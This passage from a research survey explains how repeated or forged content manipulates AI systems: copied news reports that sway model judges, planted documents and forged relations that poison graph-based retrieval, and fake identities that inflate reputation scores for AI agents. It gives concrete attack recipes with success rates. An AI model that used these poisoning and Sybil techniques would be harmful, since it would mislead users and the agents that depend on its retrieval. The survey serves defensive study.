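| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The percentages are the share of false claims each model accepted. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, since they had little to go on except the reports. Accepting a false claim was therefore not in itself a mistake, but both small models were wrong to accept more claims after seeing copies.

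The increases for the two Gemini models were not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate could hardly increase because it already accepted nearly every claim after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks less resistant in a second test that allowed the answer "unsure", where it rated 11% of the claims true after one report and 59% after three copies.

The number of outlets mattered too. When all three copies carried the same outlet's name, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. A forger who spreads a claim across several Sybil identities would therefore do better with these models than one who repeats it on a single site. Attributing the copies to three well-known outlets, Reuters, AP and BBC News, did not make any model accept more claims. Phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer, perhaps because identical text from three rivals looks odd.

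Adding more copies didn't always increase acceptance. With ten copies, acceptance fell to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4. The researchers ruled out prompt length as the cause for phi4 but didn't find another explanation.

### Repetition against credible sources

Repetition can also outweigh a model's preference for credible sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, with a source for each fact. Eleven models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts.

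When the researchers showed the social media version twice, all 13 models favored it over the government version. The repetition shifted the probability of an answer by 30 percentage points on average, even though both copies named the same account. Naming a different account in each copy increased the shift only slightly, to 34 points. But when a single copy listed both accounts as its sources, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government version. The models evidently responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of sources.

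In TrustRank, by contrast, extra pages from untrusted sites add no trust. A developer who relies on a model to prefer official sources could lose that protection if someone duplicates a single post.

Both studies tested Llama 3.2 3B, with different results. Three copies from one outlet didn't persuade it in Metales and colleagues' test, but two copies from one account did in Schuster and colleagues'. The model had to judge whether a claim was true in the first test and choose between two answers in the second. Question format matters, so neither study's percentages predict how often a deployed agent would be fooled.

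### Telling a model that reports share a source

Telling the models which reports were copies made no significant difference to the two small models and only a modest one to Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the table shows. Giving the models a table of each report's original source worked better for Flash and Llama 3.2, which then accepted 49% and 42% of the claims, but it didn't help phi4.

Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. It accepted 64% of the claims when given one report, and three copies should have left that rate about the same, but with the note it accepted none. It also accepted none of the true claims about invented people. When the researchers labeled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, its acceptance rate fell from 100% to 36%. Anyone who could attach a false note of this kind could therefore suppress a true story. Falsely labeling copies as independent had no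 significant effect on any model, so a forger would gain little from doing it.

Schuster and colleagues found that a general instruction to assess credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the original preference for official sources. Extra training worked better. In one small model, Gemma 3 4B, training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the model's original preferences.

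All of these models are small or well behind the best available in late 2026. Metales and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the smallest reasoning budget it allows. Shao and colleagues tested newer models on a cleaner problem, with six reports from two sources. They told each model which reports shared a source, how reliable the reports were and how strongly their errors were correlated.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got the weights almost exactly right. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source were worth 1.70 independent reports, and both models counted them as 1.70. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.64. Even when the second and third reports added nothing, it counted the three as 2.9 instead of 1. GPT-6 Luna, another smaller model, gave the reports too little weight.

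The strongest models can therefore do the arithmetic when told how the reports are related. An agent reading the web usually has to work out those relationships itself, and this test didn't measure how well models do that.

Shao and colleagues also found that telling models to count each source once can make their answers worse. They tested this instruction on reports that shared a source label but had independent errors, so every report deserved full weight. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction precisely and discarded good evidence, so their answers were typically about 21 percentage points from the correct probability. The same instruction helped Haiku 5.5 when the reports were fully dependent and hurt it when they were independent.

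### Showing one report per copy chain

A developer can remove copies before the model sees them instead of relying on the model's arithmetic. Metales and colleagues tested this in a simulated news stream, where a judge decided which claims another model should learn. Each lie appeared in one original report and ten copies. Software grouped the reports it recognized as copies into chains and showed the judge only the earliest report from each chain.

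| Judge | Copied lies accepted, all reports | Copied lies accepted, one per chain | Truths accepted, all reports | Truths accepted, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 14B | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

Removing copies made every judge accept fewer lies, and lowered acceptance of truths by at most 4.2 percentage points. It helped Flash least because Flash usually accepted a claim based on a single report.

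The gains were limited partly because the software missed 8% of lightly edited copies. At that rate, a forger who publishes ten such copies has a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) that at least one goes undetected and looks like a second source, and publishing more copies raises that chance.

Counting without a judge did worse. A rule that required three reports accepted every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims, because many of those had just one or two reports. A rule that required two separate chains accepted 57% of the lies and half of the true claims.

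In a second test, the researchers inserted the claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran the software on those. Showing the models only one report per chain then cut the share of copied lies that phi4 accepted from 57% to 9%, and the share that Llama 3.2 accepted from 56% to 7%. These figures overstate the method's benefit, since the same software had found the copy chains used in the test. The method also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 points for phi4 and by 10 points for Llama 3.2, which had also needed repetition to accept many true claims.

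### Why rewording defeats text matching

Text matching looks for shared runs of words, and rewording breaks them up. "The mayor opened the new bridge on Tuesday" and "On Tuesday the new bridge was opened by the mayor" share nearly all their words but no run of five. When Metales and colleagues had three language models rewrite 200 articles each, the software recognized none of the 600 rewrites. Translation, which the Pravda network often uses, should defeat text matching too.

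Rewording also made Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to accept the claims. It accepted 76% of them when given three identical copies and all of them when given three different wordings.

The researchers' answer was to compare names, numbers and quotations instead. A rewrite usually keeps the original's facts, while a journalist who covers the same event separately tends to find another witness or figure. Their score for a later report is:

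novelty = items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one ÷ all items in the later report

If eight of the ten names and numbers in a later report were already in the earlier one, the later report's novelty is 0.2. The software treats any report with a novelty below 0.4 as a copy. This rule caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, 90% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 81% of Llama 3.2's. It wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports.

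On the real articles, phi4 accepted 67% of the reworded lies when the researchers used text matching alone and 14% when they used this test. When the rewriter added invented names and quotations to make each copy look like fresh reporting, phi4 still accepted 34%.

The test is much worse at detecting ordinary journalism based on a shared source. It caught only 17% of the 63 pairs in which two outlets had drawn on the same agency story, press release or interview, because journalists add details of their own. It also ignores what a report says about the names it contains, so it could mistake a report that a minister denied something for a copy of an earlier report that the minister confirmed it. Since the judge is given only the earliest report in a chain, it would never be shown the denial.

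### Sources that collude without copying

Two people who agree on a lie, or one person with two websites, can publish separately written accounts of it. Neither account copies the other, so the text may contain nothing that links them.

Removing copied reports made almost no difference to how often phi4 accepted the colluding sources' lies. On the real articles, it accepted 62% of them when it saw all reports and 61% when it saw one per chain. The rule that required two separate chains accepted 99%, because the colluding sources had supplied exactly two.

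Better text analysis can't fully solve this. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out that software can always recover the true grouping from text only if identical text never comes from differently related sources. Two honest witnesses and two conspirators can write the same words. Metales and colleagues suggest checking who owns the outlets, when they published and whether they make the same errors, but they didn't test these checks.

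### Agents that agree because they read the same thing

Developers sometimes have several AI agents examine a question and vote. This helps if the agents make different mistakes. If each of five agents is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only 16% of the time. If all five instead make their mistakes together, because they read the same misleading page, the majority is still wrong 30% of the time.

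In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested agents that shared evidence. Each agent read a feed of social media posts that were individually accurate but selected and arranged to suggest a false or unverified rumor. In one case, the posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the start of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack and later reported his death. The agents concluded that he was the first victim, though none of the posts established this.

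The researchers tested 14 models on 1,090 rumors, and 12 of the models accepted the rumors more than 65% of the time. They then tried two ways of checking the answers. A majority vote among five agents that had read the same feed still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumors, depending on the group of models. The vote had little chance of helping, since most of the agents were wrong. A separate judge model, which saw the feed and all five agents' reports, accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. The judge had only 14 billion parameters, so a stronger one might do better.

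Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that warns an agent when no single post directly supports a claim. The monitor raised the agents' accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points, but only to 68% to 77% in the setting where they did best. An agent that rejected every claim would have scored 66%, because 158 of the 238 test claims were rumors. The agents with the monitor could also answer "uncertain", which counted as rejecting the claim.

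Giving agents different pages to read wouldn't make them fully independent, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have correlation r are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, so these ten were equivalent to about 3.5. At that correlation, any number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

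### False signs of rigor

A forger who has only one source can make it look more rigorous instead of copying it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number. In some versions, one source supported its estimate with a plausible method and valid statistics. In others, its statistics were impossible for that method, such as a margin of error more than 50 times too narrow for a sample of 2,400.

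When the source stood alone against the other three, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Jargon from an unrelated method added almost nothing, so technical language alone doesn't explain the effect. The models responded to a suitable method and precise numbers even when the two didn't fit together.

When asked to review only the claim with the narrow margin, every model identified the error at least 95% of the time. But when combining the four sources, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the claim in only 12% to 29% of cases. When they did question it, they still endorsed the source about half to three-quarters of the time. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found a similar gap on logic problems, where models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected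 when asked to check them.

Pradhan and Goley concluded that instructions to verify the statistics produced only blanket skepticism, because they lowered trust in valid statistics too. In their figures, though, some models were a little more selective. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the source) to 1 (adopting its estimate), an instruction to check whether the numbers were consistent lowered Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.24 and on valid ones by only 0.05. For GPT-5.4, the two reductions were nearly equal.

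Fabricated evidence can persuade without statistics. In *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), seven models mostly rejected false claims presented without support, but polished fabricated evidence raised their belief scores by 93% on average. Human experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, so it would have fooled many careful readers too. A reader who can't look anything up has some reason to believe a claim more when the evidence for it seems good.

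Newer models still give weight to how well supported a claim appears. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on questions the models had answered correctly. They were more likely to switch to a wrong answer if the prompt merely said that it came from an expert, a reference work or several independent sources that agreed.

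In a test where the suggested answer was right half the time, Sonnet 5 adopted the answer of a supposedly trustworthy source in 98% of cases, and Opus 5 did so in 27%. Opus 5 would be harder to fool with an invented expert, but it also more often ignored sources that corrected its mistakes.

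## Forged connections in graphs built for AI retrieval

In ordinary RAG, a language model must infer how the retrieved passages relate to one another. Graph-based RAG does much of this in advance by turning the documents into a graph of people, things and the relations between them. A forger can therefore plant false connections in the graph as well as false claims in the text.

### How the graph works

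Microsoft's GraphRAG splits documents into short chunks and has a model list the entities in each chunk and the relations between them, such as a footballer and the town where he was born. It merges the lists into one graph, groups closely connected entities into communities, and has a model summarize each community. A local search fetches the entities most similar to the question, along with their relations. A global search, meant for broad questions, uses the community summaries. LightRAG is a simpler system that combines a graph with ordinary text search.

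Graphs help most with questions that no single passage answers. *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of looking for a Stanford professor who studies Alzheimer's disease. If one passage mentions the professor's university and another mentions the research, a search that scores each passage separately may miss both. A graph connects both facts to the same person.

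HippoRAG finds such connections with personalized PageRank, in which the random surfer jumps only to chosen places, in this case the entities named in the question. The surfer jumps half the time, compared with the usual 15% for web pages, so it stays close to those entities. HippoRAG then scores each passage by adding the scores of the entities mentioned in it. On one set of multi-step questions, it put 89% of the needed passages in its top five, compared with 68% for the same text-matching model without a graph. On an easier set, it did slightly worse than that model.

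### A question spreading over a graph

One of the paper's examples is the question "In which district was Alhandra born?" One passage says that Alhandra, a Portuguese footballer, was born in Vila Franca de Xira. A second passage puts that town in the Lisbon District but doesn't mention him.

A simplified graph has four entities in a row: footballer (F), Alhandra (A), Vila Franca de Xira (V) and Lisbon District (D). Each links to its neighbors in both directions, and every jump goes to Alhandra:

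A = 0.5 + 0.5 × (F + V/2)

F = 0.5 × A/2

V = 0.5 × (A/2 + D)

D = 0.5 × V/2

The solution is 0.622 for Alhandra, 0.178 for the town, 0.156 for "footballer" and 0.044 for the district. The passage about Alhandra scores 0.956, the one about the town scores 0.222, and one about another footballer scores 0.156, so the model receives the two passages it needs.

If someone adds a document saying that Alhandra was born in an invented town in an invented district, the graph gains a link from Alhandra to that town. The real and invented towns then each score 0.116. The false document scores 0.754 because it names Alhandra, while the passage about the real town falls to 0.145.

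### Links that need nobody's consent

On the web, a spammer needs a link from a good page, so the page's owner has to add the link, sell it or fail to prevent it. A graph-based RAG system infers links from text, so anyone who can add a document can connect an invented entity to a well-known one without needing a link from someone else's site.

Personalized PageRank protects HippoRAG much less than it protects TrustRank. TrustRank's random surfer jumps only to checked sites, but HippoRAG's jumps to whatever the question names, and a forger can attach a link directly to it.

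*From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) introduced HippoRAG 2, which adds the passages themselves to the graph. The surfer can now jump to any passage, and is more likely to jump to those that closely resemble the question. A planted passage therefore receives some of the jumps, as a link farm's pages do under PageRank's uniform jump. A language model first filters out relations that are irrelevant to the question, but a false relation on the right subject should pass this filter.

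The forger still has to get a document into the collection. That's fairly easy if the system collects pages from the open web, and harder if it uses only a company's own files.

### Isolated claims and forged relations

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, tested two kinds of planted text on four sets of about 300 questions. The first stated a wrong answer, in five short texts per question. The second stated a false relation that several questions depended on, and linked it to other entities to make it look well established.

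| Questions | Ordinary RAG, isolated claims | GraphRAG, isolated claims | GraphRAG, forged relations with supporting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

The percentages are shares of questions answered wrongly, which could include some ordinary mistakes. But when the researchers used forged relations to produce one particular wrong answer, they succeeded 74% to 95% of the time, so ordinary mistakes can't explain much of the last column.

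Liang and colleagues give two reasons why isolated claims do worse against GraphRAG. When a chunk contains both the true and the false version of a fact, the model building the graph tends to record the true one. GraphRAG also gives priority to relations between entities that have many connections, and a newly invented entity has few.

The supporting text supplies the missing connections, as boosting pages do for a link farm's target. Going from no supporting relations to three raised the success rate by 40% to 60%. The benefit leveled off at about five relations, and ten added only about 1% more. A link farm's target keeps gaining from extra pages because it competes with the whole web, while a forged relation competes only with the true one.

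GraphRAG's preference for well-connected entities is also easier to exploit than PageRank, because it counts an entity's connections regardless of how important the connected entities are. The attack needed fewer than 135 tokens (roughly 100 words) of planted text per question, because each forged relation affected two or three questions on average.

The attack worked partly because of the connections and partly because the planted text presented the false relation as more recent than the true one. Without the appearance of recency, the success rate fell by about 18 percentage points on average, so defenders should be particularly suspicious of claims from unfamiliar sources that an established fact has changed.

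A master's thesis by Yingyan He (2026), *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, found no advantage for forged relations. The test used UK building rules and counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave the false value and left out the correct one. Isolated claims succeeded on 33 of 150 questions and forged relations on 22, although the thesis had predicted the opposite. The difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

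The thesis deliberately left out any claim that the false relation was newer, so it does not repeat the earlier experiment. In a separate test of three invented amendments to the rules, all 18 answers presented the invented amendment as current. The results suggest that a plausible story about why a fact changed may matter as much as the forged connections.

### Groups of false documents

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also found in *KEPo* that isolated claims did poorly, because they form small communities cut off from the rest of the graph. Their attack connects each false claim to a true fact by presenting the claim as a later development of that fact. A coordinated version then links false documents on similar subjects, so that they form a larger community and support one another.

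| System | Isolated claims | Liang and colleagues' forged relations | KEPo, separate documents | KEPo, linked documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% | 33.1% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 49.1% | 65.3% | 67.0% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 46.9% | 61.7% | 62.8% |
| Ordinary RAG | 79.8% | 79.5% | 79.8% | 80.8% |

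These are average success rates over three sets of questions, where success means the answer supported the attacker's claim. Coordination added only one or two percentage points. Most of KEPo's advantage came from tying each false document to a true fact, which a forger can do with a single document.

Every attack worked best against ordinary RAG, so the graphs provided some protection. Global search was the hardest to manipulate because it ranks whole communities, and a few planted documents have little effect on a large community's summary.

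Forged relations succeeded much less often here than in Liang and colleagues' own tests, mainly because the questions were different. On the one question set both teams used, forged relations succeeded 80% of the time with local search, compared with 89% in the earlier study.

### Changing a few words

Attackers can also damage a graph without adding any documents. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, edited a copy of Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian War. After they changed 60 of its 134,072 words, GraphRAG's accuracy on questions about the article fell from 95% to 50%, and LightRAG's fell from 90% to 45%.

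The edits targeted pronouns and other expressions that show when two sentences are about the same person or thing. Without those clues, the system split one entity into several, which broke the chains of relations that ran through it. The graph stayed about the same size, but only 28% of its original relations remained. Some of that change may be due to the model that builds the graph, which can extract different relations each time it runs.

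These edits removed true connections rather than adding false ones, as a link farm does. A second version of the attack rewrote selected passages to produce specific wrong answers and succeeded on up to 93% of the questions.

The test used only 20 to 30 questions per document, so the fall from 95% to 50% represents roughly 9 to 14 questions. Replacing words with synonyms lowered GraphRAG's accuracy only to 85%, which suggests that the choice of words mattered. The researchers edited their own copies, so they didn't test whether Wikipedia's editors would have noticed and reversed the changes. Even so, the study supports Xiao, Chen and colleagues' point in *LogicPoison* that GraphRAG's resistance to ordinary planted text depends on intact connections in the graph.

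### What the defenses achieved

Most of the defenses researchers tried barely worked. The table gives attack success rates on general-knowledge questions for the study by Liang and colleagues, and on questions about stories for the study by Chen and colleagues.

| Study | Defense | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Reword the question | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| Liang and colleagues | Let the model use its own knowledge | 91.1% | 89.0% |
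| Liang and colleagues | Label each text with a trust score | 89.2% | 45.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Reword the question | 41.6% | 41.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Tell the model to ignore planted instructions | 41.6% | 41.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Filter out suspicious commands | 41.6% | 41.0% |
| He | Check relations against official values | 15.7% | 16.7% |
| He | Check answers against the cited evidence | 15.7% | 4.6% |
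| He | Favor passages from listed official documents | 15.7% | 2.3% |

Rewording a question doesn't change which entities it names, so the system still searches the same part of the graph. The two defenses against planted instructions had little to detect because the false documents contained claims rather than instructions.

Liang and colleagues also tried to detect false passages by looking for improbable text, but this worked no better than guessing when GPT-4o had written the passages. Comparing the reasoning behind three answers to the same question stopped about 10% of attacks on the geography and medical questions and had no effect on the cybersecurity ones. The detectors that Wen and colleagues tried found at most 12% of the altered passages. A defender with an older copy could find every changed word by comparing versions, but would still have to tell malicious edits from ordinary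 ones.

*GRADA* uses connections between documents for defense. Zheng, Gema and colleagues observe that planted documents resemble the question but only weakly resemble the genuine documents fetched with them, and they rerank documents accordingly. This should work well against isolated claims, but probably less well against KEPo's documents, which mix false claims with true facts.

Information about sources was the most effective defense. Trust scores halved the success rate of forged relations, but the researchers gave the lower scores to texts they already knew were planted. A real defender would first have to decide which sources deserve less trust. Even with correct scores, the attack worked nearly half the time.

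The thesis reported a better result from filtering with a list of official documents, which works much like a seed set. Accuracy rose from 42% to 86% on questions under attack, with no measurable loss on the others. But a variant of the filter that searched the graph differently lowered accuracy by 32 points on a collection with nothing planted in it. When the system checked answers against their evidence, it refused to answer 72% of the questions under attack, which is the only reason this check looks effective in the table. Its accuracy on the other questions fell from 90% to 15%.

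The official list also had a limitation: it could filter passages but not the graph's descriptions of entities and relations, which don't record which document they came from. To test this, the thesis added a genuine amendment to the collection but left it off the list. The filter blocked the amendment's passages, but the amendment's wording still reached the model through the graph. The system answered 17 of 20 questions about the amendment correctly, compared with 3 when the amendment wasn't in the collection.

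Planted text got through in the same way, so a developer needs to check documents before building the graph. If the collection has to stay open to new sources, each relation needs a record of every document that supports it. Without that record, the system can't remove a false relation after rejecting the document it came from.

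## Fake endorsements in reputation systems for AI agents

Forged connections can also affect which other agents an AI agent hires or consults. A shopping agent might pay one unfamiliar agent for market data and another to check a translation. People dealing with strangers can rely on brands, reviews and the courts, but these help much less when software picks the seller and the job costs a cent. Reputation scores are a cheap alternative, in which agents rate those they have dealt with and others look up the ratings.

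*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how Sybil identities inflate reputation scores. One agent registers four identities and uses three of them to report good dealings with the fourth, which then appears to be a seller with three satisfied customers.

Many agents already share an owner. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. A reputation score that counts each agent as a separate endorser would give the average owner about 88 votes, though running many agents isn't dishonest in itself.

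### What Cheng and Friedman proved

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, modeled a reputation system as a fixed network of participants and links and proved that no symmetric score can withstand this attack. Traupman explains that a score is symmetric if renaming the participants doesn't change it, which means the score depends only on the pattern of links.

An attacker can manipulate a symmetric reputation score, which depends only on the pattern of links between agents, by copying the whole network. Suppose Alice's agent ranks first among 500 agents and the attacker's agent ranks 250th. The attacker creates 500 fake agents and links them to one another exactly as the original 500 are linked. The fake in Alice's position has the same links around it as Alice's agent, so a symmetric score must rate the two equally, even though no outside agent has endorsed the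 fake. A symmetric score can prevent such gains only by rating everyone the same, which makes it useless.

PageRank with a uniform jump is symmetric in this sense. TrustRank isn't, because its trust starts only from pages that people have checked.

Cheng and Friedman also showed that some scores computed from one participant's viewpoint are Sybil-proof. Copying the network doesn't help an attacker, because trust starts from the real participant, not the copy. Roughly, trust must also not grow as it passes along a chain of endorsements, or an attacker could gain by adding fakes to the chain. Splitting a chain among several identities must not increase the total score.

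A personal viewpoint isn't enough by itself, and Stannat, Ileri and colleagues have since proposed stronger requirements. The model also assumes that honest participants' links are fixed, but a real attacker can try to win their endorsements first.

### The ERC-8004 registry

ERC-8004 is a public standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026. Each agent gets an identity number that can point to a file describing its services, and other accounts can rate the agent with a number and two labels. Users decide which ratings to trust. According to the standard, averaging all of them makes the result vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one party uses many fake accounts.

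Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted*, collected all registrations and ratings on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to May 13, 2026, covering 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task.

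An agent's owner can't rate it from the account that owns it, but can easily do so from a new one. The median cost of a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. A rating can also be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this but wouldn't stop people from adding perfect scores. To raise the average of n ratings from m to a target τ, an attacker needs this many ratings of 100:

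k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

An agent with four ratings averaging 80 therefore needs four more to reach 90, which would cost about one cent on Base.

To find Sybil reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced which account first sent money to each reviewer's account. They flagged reviewers whose funding traced back to the same account, directly or through other reviewers, including across blockchains. They then removed those reviewers' ratings and recalculated every agent's score.

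| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with at least one flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in score for agents that had both kinds of rating | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

Removing the flagged ratings lowered scores on Ethereum, as one would expect if fakes had been promoting agents, but raised them on BSC, where the flagged reviewers had given lower scores than the others. Twenty BSC accounts with a common funder left 21,863 ratings on 312 agents, almost three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. Most were exactly 70, which looks automated, but 70 is an odd score for promoting an agent. The owner might have been testing software or trying to make the registry look busy.

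### What the Sybil labels can't show

Two accounts with the same funder don't necessarily have the same owner. Strangers can share a first funder if they withdraw money from the same exchange or if the same company set up their accounts. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as funders, but this wouldn't exclude an exchange that pays from an ordinary account. They didn't test their labels on accounts whose owners were known, so the labels' error rate is unknown.

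Some of the flagged reviewers may have been real customers. On Base, 770 ratings declared a payment, and 713 of them were flagged. Xiong and colleagues conclude that declaring a payment means little, because anyone can enter arbitrary data in that field. But they also matched 669 of the declared payments to real transactions, so at least 612 flagged ratings referred to a real payment. Those reviewers could have been paying their own agents, or been honest customers who happened to share a funder.

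The funding test can miss Sybils too. In one case on Base, 80 accounts each gave a perfect score to ten agents, and 79 of them then did nothing more. One operator had funded all 80 through a smart contract, so connecting them took extra tracing. The true share of Sybil reviewers could therefore be higher or lower than the share in the table. The study also didn't measure whether anyone hired a worse agent because of these ratings.

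Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean, which one extreme rating can't move far. But a median follows the majority, and if the labels are even roughly right, most ratings on BSC and Base are fake. Their other proposals, such as requiring evidence of a real transaction and limiting each funder's influence, would help more on those two chains.

### Trust as a flow

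Maximum flow scores an agent from the viewpoint of one other agent. It treats each endorsement as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust the endorser gives. The score is the most trust that can flow through these pipes from the agent requesting the score to the agent being scored.

Suppose a buyer trusts Ann's agent up to 10 and Ben's agent up to 6. Ann's agent endorses an honest translator up to 5, and Ben's endorses the same translator up to 4. The translator's score is 9.

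Ben's agent has also endorsed a stranger, but only up to 2. The stranger is one of 1,000 fakes, which endorse one another and a fraudulent translator at 100 each. A count of endorsers would favor the fraudulent translator by 1,000 to 2. But the maximum flow to that translator is only 2, because trust can reach the fakes only through the endorsement from Ben's agent.

In general, the maximum flow equals the smallest total link capacity that must be cut to separate the buyer from the target. Here, cutting Ben's link of 2 is enough, even if the fraud adds a million more fakes. The fraud can raise its score only by getting more trust from honest agents. Passing trust around in a circle doesn't increase the maximum flow, whereas under TrustRank a link farm can still use a circle to multiply the trust that leaks to it.

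But the limit applies to each agent's score separately. Each of the 1,000 fakes can score 2, because every calculation can use the whole of Ben's link. A buyer willing to hire any agent with a score of at least 1 would accept any of the fakes. An honest newcomer whose only endorsement is worth 2 would have the same score as they do.

### Anduin's payment-based ratings

Payments can serve as the capacities, since they cost money to make. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied maximum flow to 66 million payments made through x402, a system that lets software pay for individual web requests. They did the work at Circle, the company that issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most of these payments. Circle could benefit if agents came to judge one another by such payments.

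The payments, made between March and August 2026, totaled only $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. Paying someone to check each job makes no sense for payments that small, because the minimum charge for a check can be a dollar.

In Anduin, trust flows from a buyer to the sellers it has paid, then to those sellers' other customers, and finally to new sellers those customers have paid. Fake customers can pay a fake seller as much as they like, because the money stays with the same owner, but to connect themselves to a real buyer they have to pay sellers the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues proved that a fake seller's rating can't exceed the total that fake customers pay those real sellers, however many identities the attacker creates.

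The tests covered strict maximum flow and two looser versions. Suppose a buyer has paid a data service $4. Another customer has paid $8 to the service and $8 to a new seller, and a third has paid $1 to each.

- Strict maximum flow rates the new seller at 4, because only $4 of trust can leave the buyer.
- The summed version lets each customer draw on the buyer's $4 separately, which gives 4 + 1, or 5.
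- The amplified version pools those two allowances, which gives 8.

The looser versions are useful because the strict one often can't separate the candidates. It produced ties for 78% of buyers.

To compare methods, Ramji and colleagues calculated ratings from 90 days of payments and checked the first new seller each buyer paid in the next 30 days. They could use only 813 of 136,646 buyers, because the rest didn't buy from an established seller they had never paid before. They then simulated adding a fake seller and calculated the cheapest way to raise its rank in all 813 buyers' lists.

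| Ranking method | Buyers whose next seller was ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Number of customers who share a seller with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Amount those customers spent | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Strict maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

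Amplified flow predicted purchases almost as well as counting customers with a seller in common, but capturing first place cost 23 times as much under amplified flow, and capturing a top-ten place cost about 11 times as much. The customer count also takes the buyer's viewpoint and is still much cheaper to manipulate, which shows that taking the buyer's viewpoint isn't enough to protect a ranking.

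The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the 90 days, or about $10 per buyer. That is far more than the price of a fake ERC-8004 rating, but a fake seller could still profit if it later won more than a fifth of the buyers' spending. Capturing only the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, would cost $291.

The true cost could be lower, since the attacker might use or resell the services bought from real sellers. The proof assumes that the attacker owns none of the sellers the buyer already uses. An attacker who owned one could have fake customers pay it and get the money back. The summed and amplified ratings could then rise for little more than transaction fees, while the strict rating could gain no more than the buyer had paid that seller. A swindler might therefore run a cheap, honest service first, much as web spammers built honey pots.

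The test measured what buyers bought next, not whether they were satisfied. Anduin also can't rate anything for a buyer with no payment history, or a new seller until a connected customer has paid it.

### Weighting by competence

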